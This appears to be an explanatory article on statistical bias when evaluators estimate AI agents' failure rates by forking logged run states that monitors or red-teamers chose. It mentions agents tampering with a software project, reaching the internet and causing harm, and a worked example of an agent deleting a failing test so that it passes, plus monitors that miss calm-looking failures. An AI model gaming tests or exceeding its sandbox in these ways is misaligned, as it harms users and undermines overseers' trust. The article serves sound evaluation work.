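# Selection bias when monitors or red-teamers choose which logged agent states to fork

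## How a logged agent run is forked and what the forks measure

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads what has happened so far in a task and chooses the next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Companies and public institutes test agents to find out how often they fail, and a failure may be anything from broken code to an attack on a computer outside the test. Software logs each test, and evaluators can restore a logged run to a point partway through and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end badly is the failure rate for that point. Selection bias arises when a monitor or a person picks a point because it looks suspicious, and somebody then treats its failure rate as the agent's failure rate in general.

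### The run, its log and the logged state

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of the parts. A scaffold is the software that calls the model and manages its tools and context. The tools usually act inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do little harm. A log is any record the system produces, including instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, timestamps and error codes. A step is one round of action and result. Runs can be long; in cybersecurity tests that went wrong at the AI company Anthropic, single runs took 10 to 34 hours, and the log of one model, Claude Mythos 5, holds about 1,880 actions.

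The text of a log is usually not enough to resume from. If the agent installed a package at step 5 and started a database at step 9, a fresh sandbox contains neither. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved in a clean run, interrupted each run at a random point and tried to recover. When they restored only the chat history and replayed the recorded actions, 6% of the tasks were still solved. Restoring the files as well raised this to 48%, and starting again from the beginning raised it to 100%. When a live model continued the run instead of a replay, it solved 28% of the tasks with only the chat history restored and 34% with the files restored too. A live model can notice that something is missing and try to repair it. This is a problem for an evaluator because an agent repairing a half-restored machine is no longer in the situation that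 the log recorded.

A logged state has to include everything needed to resume a recorded run at one step, meaning the agent's history and the condition of its environment. Current tools save most of this, mainly so that work isn't lost in a crash. One such tool is Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the manual page *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the agent's messages, the files in selected directories and the history of events, but loses running processes, the contents of memory and any effects outside the sandbox. By default it also deletes its saved states once an evaluation finishes successfully, so anyone who wants to fork later has to arrange in advance to keep them. The evaluation group METR reports in *Checkpointing & resume* that most current agents do not yet support this kind of saving.

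### Making a fork

A fork is a fresh continuation of the agent from a logged state, with new randomness. Most of the randomness comes from the model, which draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so two continuations of the same state can part ways within a sentence. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, describe the procedure in unusual detail. They forked coding agents at work on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, as follows:

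1. Start a fresh container (a self-contained copy of the task's computer) and re-run the recorded commands in order, up to the chosen step.
2. After every command, compare the output and the changed files with the record, and drop the run if they differ.
3. Hand the agent the recorded messages up to that step, with nothing added.
4. Give it a new random seed and whatever remains of its step budget. A fork from step 30 of a 100-step budget gets 70 steps.
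5. Let it finish, and grade the result with the benchmark's own tests.

A saved snapshot of the container can replace the first step. Shen and colleagues took snapshots at intervals so that later forks had less to replay. They also tested their forking setup by forking from step 0, where forks should behave like ordinary runs. They found no significant difference in any of the five cases, but with eight ordinary runs per task, they could have detected only a large one.

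### State value, overall rate and conditional rate

The state value V(h) is the probability that the agent fails if it continues from state h. (Shen and colleagues define V as the probability of success, so their figures are converted to failures here.) V depends on the agent and its remaining budget, and the same history may have a lower V with more steps left. V can also change abruptly. In one run on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, 23 of 32 forks from the state before step 6 failed. At step 6 the agent ran an innocuous file search that turned it towards the wrong part of the code, and all 32 forks from the next state failed.

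A natural run starts at the beginning of a task and involves no state that anyone has picked. The overall failure rate, p, is the share of natural runs that end in failure. When UK AISI reviewed 122 cybersecurity runs after an agent had tampered with a real software project, it found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or 8%. Even a rate of this kind should be reported with the models it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the affected runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs (21%), which leaves one among the other 79.

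The conditional failure rate is the average failure rate of forks from a chosen set of states. A made-up example shows how far it can lie from p. A coding agent has to make a web shop's failing price test pass. The proper way is to correct the rounding of prices; the failure is to delete the test. Out of 1,000 natural runs, this is how things stand at step 10:

| Situation at step 10 | Runs | V(h) | Runs that go on to fail |
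|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has found the rounding error | 900 | 0.02 | 18 |
| It is still searching | 80 | 0.15 | 12 |
| It has opened the test file and called the test "probably outdated" | 20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| All runs | 1,000 | | 40 |

The overall failure rate is 4%, but the rate among forks from the "probably outdated" states is 50%. Still, 30 of the 40 failures come from states that would not worry anyone.

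### Reasons to fork at all

*Divergent Paths* (2026) treats a logged run as one realization of a random process, in which identical starts can lead to success or failure. The logged outcome may be an unusual one. When Anthropic resampled a run in which a model had called off its attack, the model called it off again in only 5.5% of continuations.

The stronger motive for forking is to save time and compute. The worst failures are rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had got onto the open internet and done harm there. A first automatic pass sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found only the four incidents the company already knew about. Repeating whole runs until something similar happens again is hopeless if each run takes a day. Each attempt also uses a lot of compute. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) points out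 that a coding agent may reprocess its whole growing history at every step, and that failed runs tend to be longer.

Forking saves money in two ways. The smaller saving comes from not repeating the shared beginning of the runs. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forks runs to train a small model under a larger one's supervision. Compared with seven separate runs, this generated about 19% fewer tokens (fragments of text) on a set of simulated household tasks and 31% fewer on a shopping task. The much larger saving comes from starting at the risky moment. In the price-test example, an evaluator needs 50 natural runs, on average, to see one "probably outdated" state, and 100 to see one such state end in a deleted test. Fifty forks from a single saved state of this kind would produce about 25 deletions. This saving gives evaluators a reason to fork the least typical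 states.

### Why a single state's estimate survives the choice

Choosing which state to fork does not bias the estimate for that state, as Chen and colleagues prove in a short proposition. They hold fixed the original run and the choice of fork point. That choice could depend only on things that happened before the new random draws. Each fork therefore fails with probability V(h), by definition, so the expected share of failures among k forks is V(h). The argument holds even if the chooser had seen how the original run ended, because that ending is part of what stays fixed.

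The proof requires that the restored state lead to the same distribution of continuations as the uninterrupted run, and that the draws be fresh. The second condition is easy to break without noticing. If an evaluator picks a state because the run later failed, makes four forks, and counts the original ending as a fifth continuation, the estimated failure rate will average 0.6 for a state whose true rate is 0.5. Forking many states and reporting only those whose forks failed most often also inflates the estimate, because some rank high by luck. New forks from the same states remove this bias. A similar bias probably affected Shen and colleagues, who looked for points where abandoning a run and starting again would be worthwhile. They selected the points by estimated success rates, which predicted that 45% of restarts would succeed, and 39% of 240 real restarts did. The shortfall is in the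 direction such selection produces, though its 95% interval, from 15 points below the prediction to 4 above, includes zero.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the forks are independent, the variance of the estimate is V(h)(1 − V(h))/k. For a state with a V of 0.5, eight forks give a standard error of 0.18 and 32 forks give 0.09. Eight forks with no failures are still compatible with a V of about 0.3. Shen and colleagues repeated their eight-fork estimates at 30 states and got a median difference of zero, but at one state the two estimates differed by 0.38. Some evaluators choose a biased estimate for this reason. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for judging the alarms of robot monitors, replaces the raw share of successful branches with a deliberately low estimate because the initial number of branches is small.

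### From single states to a rate for the agent

The bias enters at the next step, when someone averages V over the chosen states and reports the result as the agent's failure rate. The average is a valid failure rate conditional on those states, but how close it is to p depends on how they were chosen.

There is one kind of set for which it works. Take all natural runs, stop each at the same step t, and average the state values. The result is p, whichever t one takes:

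p = E[V(hₜ)] for every fixed t,

where E is the average over natural runs. The reason is that V at step 10 already averages over every way the run could continue, and the outer average covers every way it could have reached step 10, so between them they cover all whole runs in their natural proportions. In the table, 900 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.50 makes 40 failures per 1,000 runs, or 4%. At step 0 the formula gives each task's own failure rate, averaged over the tasks in their usual mix. At the last step every V is 0 or 1 and the formula simply counts failures. Runs that finish before step t have to stay in the average with their final 0 or 1, otherwise the quick successes (or the quick disasters) drop out.

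Mathematicians call a quantity with this behaviour a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) explains the term with a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the present holdings. V still rises and falls within a single run, and Shen and colleagues note that these changes must add up to the difference between the run's starting value and its outcome. A run of the price-test task that ends in failure starts at 0.04 and finishes at 1, so V rises by 0.96 in total. A chooser who can spot trouble will pick states where part of that rise has already happened.

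Forks from a representative set of starting states would therefore recover p. An evaluator could draw natural runs at random, fork each one at step 10 and average the results. The step has to be the same for every run. Drawing at random from all logged steps instead gives long runs more weight, and where failed runs are longer, the average will usually be above p.

The representative design has only a modest advantage over running new whole runs. For the price-test agent, ten forks from each of 100 random runs estimate the 4% with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The standard error would be 2.0 points with only the 100 original endings and 0.6 with 1,000 new whole runs. The forks are less precise than new whole runs because forks of one state share whatever was peculiar about that state. Doing the whole runs instead would add little more than the computation for the beginnings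 that forking skips.

So evaluators tend to work from flags, which mark states as candidates for forking. Three kinds of chooser set these flags. An automatic monitor applies a rule or a trained score to every run; *RESCUE* evaluates robot monitors of this kind, which raise alarms. A model judge is a language model that reads the log and picks out a step. *DiagEval* (2026), which uses agents to test software through its graphical interface, has a judge that searches a failed run for the earliest step from which another attempt could still show whether the agent or the software was at fault. A human red-teamer, whose job is to make the system misbehave, chooses by experience and hunch, and may look for the moment just before an agent commits to a harmful plan.

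## How choosing suspicious states distorts the average

The average of V equals the overall failure rate when the evaluator takes one state from every natural run, all at the same step. If a monitor marks some of those states as suspicious and the evaluator forks only the marked ones, the average leaves out the unmarked states. A short formula gives the resulting error.

### The covariance formula

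Let S be 1 for a chosen state and 0 for every other state. E[S] is then the share of states that the evaluator chose, and the mean of V over the chosen states is E[SV] / E[S]. Subtracting the true mean, E[V] = p, gives

E[SV] / E[S] − E[V] = (E[SV] − E[S] E[V]) / E[S] = Cov(S, V) / E[S].

The covariance in the numerator measures whether being chosen is correlated with failure. It is positive if the chosen states have a higher average V than the rest and negative if they have a lower one. If a random number generator chooses the states, the covariance differs from zero only by chance.

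The denominator, E[S], matters just as much as the covariance. A covariance is an average over all states, so if the monitor marks only 2% of them, the other 98% dilute it. The average over forks covers only the marked states, and dividing by E[S] undoes the dilution. In the price-test example, the covariance between V and being in a "probably outdated" state is only 0.0092. Dividing it by 0.02 gives 0.46, the full difference between the true 4% and the 50% that the forks show.

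The same error can also be written as

(1 − E[S]) × (mean V of the chosen states − mean V of the others).

When only flagged states are forked, the estimate is biased by half of the gap in failure rate between flagged and unflagged states if the flag covers half of all states, and by 98% of the gap if it covers 2%. The bias is therefore largest when a flag is rare and closely tied to failure, which is the kind of flag that people who build monitors aim for.

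Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls the formula a trivial variation of an identity that Hartley and Ross used in 1954. Survey researchers apply it to people who don't answer. According to *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012), which cites Bethlehem (1988), the bias depends on the covariance between a person's answer and their probability of responding. This version also applies when an evaluator chooses states partly by chance, with each state's selection probability replacing S.

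### An example with 10,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator has logs of 10,000 natural runs. A monitor checks each run once, at the same step, and flags 2% of them.

| State at the checked step | Runs | Average V | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 0.1% | 9.8 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.498% | 49.8 |

If 2% of states are flagged, and runs forked from them fail 20% of the time while runs from the rest fail 0.1% of the time, the true failure rate is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00498, or about one run in 200. An evaluator who forks only the flagged states and reports the plain average will report 20%, about 40 times the true rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its tests on deliberately difficult conversations, saying that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

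The factor of forty is the share of all failures that pass through a flagged state (40 of 49.8, or 80%) divided by the share of all runs that the monitor flags (2%). A monitor that catches more failures while flagging the same number of runs therefore inflates the plain average more. If the monitor still flagged 200 runs but caught every failure, the forks would fail 24.9% of the time, fifty times the true rate.

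Multiplying the failure rate from flagged states by the flag rate gives 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%. This is far closer to p, but it is a fifth too low because it treats the unflagged runs as if they never failed. It estimates the share of runs that pass through a flagged state and then fail, which is only a lower bound on p. Forks from flagged states can't show how far p is above that bound. If the unflagged runs failed 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, p would be 0.89%, more than twice the bound, yet every fork the evaluator made would look the same. Checking this requires forks from unflagged states, and at a V of 0.1%, an evaluator has to make 1,000 of them to expect a single failure.

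Mixing in a few ordinary states does not solve the problem by itself. If the evaluator forks each flagged state with probability 50% and each unflagged state with probability 1%, the sample will contain about 100 flagged and 98 unflagged states, and their plain average will be 10%. Unflagged states are still underrepresented, so the evaluator would have to weight each state by the inverse of its selection probability to correct the average.

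### Why more forks do not help

Meng rewrites the covariance formula so that it separates the quality of a sample from its quantity. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a fraction f of cases and 0 for the rest is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f, which is E[S], gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being chosen and the outcome, f is the fraction chosen, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over the whole population. The identity is exact and holds however the states were chosen.

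In the example of 10,000 runs, the formula treats every state as having one fork, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator sees only the 200 forks from flagged states. On average, the correlation between flag and failure is 0.396, the middle term is √(0.98 / 0.02) = 7, and the spread of the scores is 0.0704. Their product is 0.195, which is the 19.5-percentage-point gap between the 0.5% failure rate across all states and the 20% rate among flagged states.

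If the evaluator averages many forks from each state, the scores settle towards V and σ shrinks. But the correlation grows by the same factor, because noise no longer weakens the relationship between flags and failures. If V is exactly 20% at every flagged state and 0.1% everywhere else, ρ rises to 1 and σ falls to 0.0279, and the product is still 0.195. With ten forks from each flagged state, the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 1.8 points; with a thousand, it is plus or minus 0.2. Both intervals are far from the true average of 0.5%, although the narrower one looks more trustworthy.

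An unweighted average of forks from the 200 flagged states estimates p less accurately than a single natural run picked at random, no matter how many forks are averaged. The single-run estimate is very crude, since it is 0% if the run succeeds and 100% if it fails, but its root-mean-square error is only 7 points.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so to the survey. Even this small correlation produces an error of about 2.5 points when 1% of eligible voters respond, because the middle term is then about 10. By Meng's calculation, 2.3 million such answers give an estimate about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample would. The correlation for the flagged agent states is about eighty times larger, as one would expect when states are flagged for looking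 suspicious.

A larger log does not help either. Meng shows that the error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ√(N − 1), where N is the population size. With 10,000 runs, the error is about 40 standard errors. If the evaluator collects 100,000 runs and applies the same monitor, the bias remains 19.5 points and the number of flagged states grows to 2,000. The estimate then looks more precise, but its error has grown to 125 standard errors. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

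A large enough sample can overcome biased selection. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) describes a sample that covers 99% of the population, where even a somewhat biased choice leaves almost no error. Extra forks help an evaluator in this way only if they come from different runs, and from nearly all of them. Suppose someone lowers the monitor's threshold until it catches every failure and flags half of the runs. The average is then 1%, still twice the true rate. To get within 10% of the true rate this way, the monitor would have to flag 91% of all runs.

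An evaluator cannot calculate ρ from the chosen states alone, because S is 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate it for the election only because the votes were eventually counted. Evaluators are better placed than pollsters because they can fork unflagged states too, while pollsters cannot make people respond.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had used the identity to criticise a large COVID-19 survey, points out that the identity does not directly apply when the outcomes themselves contain measurement error. This matters for automated grading. Suppose the software that grades the forks wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as failures. The measured failure rate at flagged states rises only from 20% to 20.8%, but the rate over all runs triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. The flagged average is then 20.3 points above the true rate over all runs, with 19.3 points due to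 selection and 1.0 due to grading. Sampling more representative states would remove the selection error, but the estimate would still be three times the true rate.

### When suspicious states fail less often

So far the flagged states have failed more often than the others, but they need not. Suppose the agent and the 10,000 runs stay the same, but the new monitor reacts to noise: error messages, failed commands, the same command tried five times, or the word "exploit" in an ordinary security task. Much of this is normal in debugging. The 200 runs in which the agent is drifting towards a failure happen to be tidy, with every command succeeding, so the new monitor flags none of them. It flags 500 of the other runs, where V averages 0.1%.

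Forks from these 500 states fail 0.1% of the time, while the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, so the agent appears five times safer than it is. The covariance is negative because the 5% of runs with flags contain only 1% of the failures. Multiplying by the flag rate increases the error, giving 0.005%, a hundredth of the true rate. An evaluator who pools both monitors' flags gets 5.8%, so the estimates for the same agent now include 20%, 0.1% and 5.8%.

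False alarms about harmless runs are common enough to take this seriously. When Shen and colleagues tested model judges on successful runs, the newest ones reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs by one agent and in all 10 by another. But false alarms alone only pull the flagged average down towards the ordinary rate, p. For the average to fall below p, the monitor also has to miss failures disproportionately, as it might with an agent whose bad runs look calm.

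A failure rate of 0.5% can be overstated by tens of points but understated by at most half a point, and the correlation reflects this asymmetry. For the noise-driven monitor, ρ is −0.013, which is close to zero but also close to its lower limit. With 5% of runs flagged and 0.5% failing, ρ cannot go below −0.016, the value it would reach if the monitor missed every failure. Meng warns about such limits, which become severe when selection or the outcome is rare. When failures are rare, a correlation near zero is therefore only weak evidence that selection bias is small.

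The direction of the bias may also differ between kinds of failure. In Meng's framework, the quality of a dataset depends on the quantity one wants to estimate. A monitor built to catch agents that tamper with tests may flag states where tampering is forty times more likely than usual but accidental deletion of a user's files is less likely. Estimates from forks of those states would then overstate the rate of tampering and understate the rate of deletion.

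### Long runs contribute more states

All these calculations used one state per run. But an evaluator may fork several states from the same log, which distorts the average even if nobody looks for anything suspicious.

Suppose an evaluation has 900 runs of quick tasks, which always take 20 steps and fail 1% of the time, and 100 runs of long tasks, which always take 180 steps and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.9%. But the quick runs and the long runs each contain 18,000 steps in total, so if the evaluator draws states at random from the whole log, half of them come from long runs. The average V is then 5.5%, almost three times the overall failure rate.

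Statisticians call this informative cluster size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the example of dental patients. People with few teeth left tend to have bad ones, so teeth look healthier in an average over all teeth than in one that weights each patient equally. Both averages are valid, but they describe different populations. For an agent, the average over all states is the chance of failure from a randomly chosen state. The overall failure rate is the share of runs that fail, so estimating it requires weighting every run equally.

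Common ways of picking states favour long runs. Shen and colleagues forked at the start, at every fifth step up to step 50, at every tenth step after that, and just before the end. A 20-step run therefore yields 5 states and a 100-step run yields 16. This did not bias their study, which traced V within single runs, but pooling the forks to estimate a failure rate would give long runs more weight. Monitors that check every step also tend to favour long runs. If a harmless step has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a 20-step run has a 2% chance of at least one flag and a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance.

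Flags also tend to come in clumps, since an agent that looks suspicious at step 40 will often look suspicious at step 41. If the first monitor also checked every later step in its 200 flagged runs, it might flag 180 of them only once, at states where V averages 15%, and the other 20 at 50 steps each, with V around 65% throughout. Counting each run once, the average is still 20%, but pooling all 1,180 flagged states gives 57%. Multiplying this by the 2% of runs that have a flag gives 1.15%, more than twice the true rate. With one state per run, that multiplication could only come out too low. The pooled data also contains less independent evidence than 1,180 states would suggest, because 1,000 of them come from just 20 runs.

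Medical researchers face the same problem when they test treatments on whole groups of patients. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* gives differences in staff experience between large and small hospitals as one possible cause. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* analyses a trial called TRIGGER. Where the two kinds of average differed by more than 10%, the differences all went in the same direction, which suggests that cluster size mattered, although chance remains possible. There is no formal test for the problem, and the paper recommends calculating both averages and comparing them. An evaluator with several forked states per run can do the same without collecting more data.

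Giving every run equal weight solves the problem in the example with quick and long tasks, where the task fixes the length in advance, but it is only a partial solution when length depends on how the run goes. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed after one step, and the other half continue to a second step and always fail. The true failure rate is 50%. The starting state has a V of 0.5, and the state before the second step has a V of 1. Pooling every state from which the agent acts gives 67%, and drawing one state at random from each run still gives 62.5%. The starting state gets full weight in the short runs but only half weight in the long ones, so its weight isn't known until the run is over.

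## Choosing during a run and choosing with hindsight

Hindsight selection means choosing a state after seeing what happened later in the same run. A reviewer who opens a finished transcript usually knows how the run ended, while a monitor that flags runs in progress can use only the steps so far, not the run's eventual length or outcome. Both may pick the same state, and forks from it fail at the rate V(h) in either case. But to estimate the overall failure rate p from these forks, an evaluator also has to know how often runs reach such states. Counting the picks gives that frequency only if the picks did not depend on what happened later in the run.

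### Flags raised while the run is in progress

Let τ be the step at which a monitor first flags a run. Then

p = P(flag) × E[V at τ | flag] + P(no flag) × P(failure | no flag).

V at τ is the value of the state in which the monitor raised the flag, or 1 if the failure has already happened. An evaluator can estimate every term on the right-hand side: the share of flagged runs by counting, V by forking, and the failure rate of unflagged runs by letting them finish.

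Suppose a monitor checks every step of the price-test agent, which deletes the test in 40 of 1,000 natural runs. The first flags come at different points:

| When the monitor first flags the run | Runs | Average V at the flag | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the test file early on | 30 | 0.20 | 6 |
| The agent opens the test file after several failed repairs | 40 | 0.40 | 16 |
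| The agent has already deleted the test | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Never | 922 | | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | | 40 |

The monitor flags 7.8% of runs, and V averages 38.5% at the flags, so flagged runs contribute 3 percentage points to the estimate. Unflagged runs add 1 point, for a total of 4%. Leaving out the eight runs in which the agent had already deleted the test would lower the estimate to 3.2%. These runs are easy to omit because forking them would reveal nothing new.

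The formula holds because a rule that uses only the past can't distinguish between natural runs that reach the same state h, since the state includes the whole history up to that step. The rule therefore raises its first flag at h in all of these runs or in none of them. If it flags them, it includes both the runs that will succeed and those that will fail, so a share V(h) of them goes on to fail. Adding up these failures over all states gives the total among flagged runs, and the formula counts the failures in unflagged runs directly.

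Mathematicians call such a τ a stopping time. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, defines a stopping time as one for which the information available at step n is enough to determine whether τ has come by then. The earlier formula for a fixed step t is the special case in which the rule flags every run at step t. The intuition again comes from the fair game. If the number of rounds is limited, no quitting rule based only on past rounds can change a gambler's expected holdings. A flagging rule may involve chance, as when a monitor flags one step in a hundred at random, as long as the random numbers are independent of what the agent does next.

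The formula never uses the original endings of the flagged runs, so a safety system can halt every run at its first flag without harming the evaluation. The forks show what would have happened, as long as they start from the state before the system intervened. The unflagged runs still have to finish and be graded.

### Picks made from finished transcripts

Suppose that 3.33% of runs reach a risky state with a V of 30%, and that the agent never fails in any other way. Out of 10,000 runs, 333 reach the state and 100 fail, so p is 1%. A reviewer reads the transcripts of the 100 failed runs and correctly picks the risky state in each one as the point where the run could still have either failed or succeeded.

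Fresh forks from the picked states fail 30% of the time, which is the right value of V. But if the evaluator multiplies this by the 1% of runs in which the reviewer picked a state, the result is 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. The other runs add nothing to the estimate because none of them failed.

The reviewer passed over 233 runs that reached the same state and then succeeded. A monitor working during the runs could not have told these runs from the ones that went on to fail, and would have flagged all 333, giving 3.33% × 30% = 1%. Picking only from failed runs already accounts for the chance of failure, and multiplying by V applies it a second time. The estimate is therefore V times the true value, so the error is worst where failure was unlikely. At a state with a V of 5%, the estimate would be one twentieth of the true value.

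None of this undermines results about a single state, such as the 5.5% of continuations in which Anthropic's model called off its attack again. But it is a mistake to treat the number of states picked as the number of times agents get into such a situation.

An evaluator who has only finished transcripts can still correct the count by turning the reviewer's pick into a rule that uses only what happened up to that point, and applying it to every log, including the successful ones. Agents rarely reach exactly the same state twice, so the rule has to describe a kind of state, such as "has found a password and has not yet reported it". V will vary among the matching states, so hindsight can bias the estimate again. Suppose the average V is still 30%, but half of the 333 matches have a V of 50% and half have a V of 10%. The failed runs will mostly have passed through the more dangerous states,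 so forks from matches in failed runs will fail 43% of the time, compared with 24% for forks from matches in successful runs. If the evaluator counts all the matches but forks only those from failed runs, the estimate of p is 1.44%, which is now too high. To avoid this, the evaluator has to fork a random sample of all the matches.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of states when nobody has looked at the outcomes. Suppose a monitor scores each step using only the past, and the evaluator then forks every run at its highest-scoring step. This choice uses hindsight because identifying that step requires the scores of all the later steps. For example, suppose 100 runs reach a warning state with a score of 6 and a V of 30%. In 30 of them the agent goes on to a state with a score of 9, after which it always fails, and in the other 70 it recovers. The evaluator forks the 70 runs that recover at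 the warning state and the other 30 at the later state. The average V is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 100% = 51%, although only 30% of these runs fail. Forking each run at the first step with a score of at least 6 gives the correct 30%. Choosing the last flag in a run also requires knowing the later steps, while the first flag, the third flag, and the first flag after step 20 are all valid choices because they can be identified during the run. With any of these, runs that never get the flag in question count as unflagged.

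### Forks used to choose and forks used to measure

An evaluator who keeps the states whose forks failed most often, and reports the failure rate from those same forks, overstates it. The size of the overstatement depends on how much the states' true failure rates differ.

In the extreme case, the states' observed failure rates differ only by luck. If 1,000 states all have a V of 10% and we fork each one ten times, about 70 will have three or more failures. If we keep only those 70, their original forks will have failed 32% of the time, but ten new forks from each will fail 10% of the time. This is regression to the mean. We selected the states because their original forks happened to fail unusually often, and that bad luck doesn't carry over to new forks. Pooling the old forks with the new ones gives 21%, and even with 90 new forks per state, the pooled figure is 12%.

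In practice, some states really are more dangerous than others. If 900 states have a V of 5% and 100 have a V of 40%, the same procedure mostly selects the dangerous ones, keeping about 94 states of which 83 have a V of 40%. The failure rate for the selected states is 43% in the forks used to choose them and 36% in fresh forks. This inflation is smaller than before, but an evaluator cannot measure it without making the fresh forks.

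Using separate forks for choosing and for measuring removes the inflation completely, whatever the rule for choosing was.

The same principle applies to choosing a rule. Suppose an evaluator lowers a monitor's threshold until it catches every failure in the log, and then applies the stopping-rule formula to that log. The failure rate of unflagged runs will be zero because of how the evaluator set the threshold, but the monitor may miss some failures on new runs. Setting the threshold on half of the runs and applying it to the other half avoids this bias.

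*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to a different kind of test. Evaluators divide a dangerous task into milestones, start an agent from a prepared state before each one, and hope to see no successes. Ten failures in ten attempts at each of four milestones can support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The claim covers up to 169 attempts at single milestones if any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. This kind of guarantee requires the evaluator to decide, before seeing any results, which milestones to test, how many times to test them, and what counts as passing. An evaluator who decides afterwards has to recalculate the error rate. For example, if an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of showing no successes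 on each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of showing none on at least one of them, and the evaluator could report that one.

### Splitting runs without losing track of their weight

The stopping-rule formula handles one flag per run. But an evaluator may want to fork a run when it first looks suspicious, fork the forks when they look worse, and so on until some fail. The resulting estimate can stay unbiased at any depth if the evaluator keeps track of the weights.

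The monitor in the earlier example flags 2% of runs, and the failure rate is 20% after a flag and 0.1% without one, so p is 0.498%. The evaluator starts 1,000 natural runs, each with weight 1/1,000. When the monitor flags a run, the evaluator replaces it with ten forks, each of which gets a tenth of its weight. The other runs continue unchanged. At the end, about 40 of the 200 forks have failed, with a total weight of 0.4%, and about one unflagged run has failed, with a weight of 0.1%. The weights of the failed runs add up to p on average, whereas the unweighted share of failures would be 3.5%. Each fork fails with probability V and carries a tenth of the weight, so ten forks contribute as much on average as the original run would have. For the same reason, the evaluator can split a fork again at a later flag.

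In this example, splitting adds 180 continuations and reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.14 percentage points. Reaching the same standard error without splitting would take about 2,400 natural runs. Making more forks at each flag would help little, because the standard error cannot fall below 0.13 points. The remaining error comes from chance variation in how many runs the monitor flags and how many unflagged runs fail.

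Chemists developed this idea into the weighted ensemble method, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate molecules binding to each other. The simulation pauses at intervals, sorts the trajectories into bins, and evens out the number in each bin. *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* (Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, 2008) describes the two operations this requires. If a bin has too few trajectories, the method splits one into M copies, each with 1/M of its weight. If a bin has too many, the method merges pairs by keeping one trajectory, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and giving it the pair's combined weight. For example, if the weights are 0.03 and 0.01, the heavier trajectory survives with 75% probability and then carries 0.04, so its expected weight is still 0.03.

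An evaluator can legitimately save computation on uneventful runs by merging them. Abandoning them instead would remove their weight, along with any failures they would have led to.

Zhang and colleagues show that the method stays exact when the next step depends on the whole history, as it does for an agent. They tested it on a random walker that avoids squares it has already visited. With the weighted method, 10.865% of walkers reached the far wall, with an uncertainty of 0.015 percentage points, compared with 10.854% in plain simulation. The bins may also change during the simulation. Results still matched when the program drew the number of bins at random before each round. In *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling*, Aristoff (2016) proved that the method is unbiased in a very general setting, including when bins adapt to the simulation. An evaluator may therefore revise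 the suspicion criteria halfway through, as long as the revision uses only what the runs have done so far.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause a language model at checkpoints, sort its partial responses into bins, give every occupied bin about the same number of continuations, and split the bin's weight equally among them. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any way of sorting. Their theory also shows that the variance is smaller if the partial responses in a bin have similar chances of ending in the rare event. Those chances are the state values V, so an ideal monitor for this purpose would rank states by V, though its scores need not equal V.

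How much the sorting matters is clear from their test with a small story-writing model. They estimated how often it continues a harmless opening about a cabinet with something toxic. More than a million ordinary samples put the rate at about 1.24 in 100,000, and each method then had 14,336 samples to estimate it:

| How the method sorted partial stories | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
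|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal activity, later by toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 | 0.18 |

Random sorting is also unbiased, and its average is within one standard error of the reference. But its estimate was zero in 91% of repetitions and far too large in the rest. An evaluator who ran it once would probably conclude that the model never writes toxic stories. Sorting by toxicity score did worse than ordinary sampling because the score measures how toxic the text already is, and a story about to turn toxic may still score low. For the same reason, a monitor that reacts only to misbehaviour already under way would probably be a poor guide for splitting agent runs.

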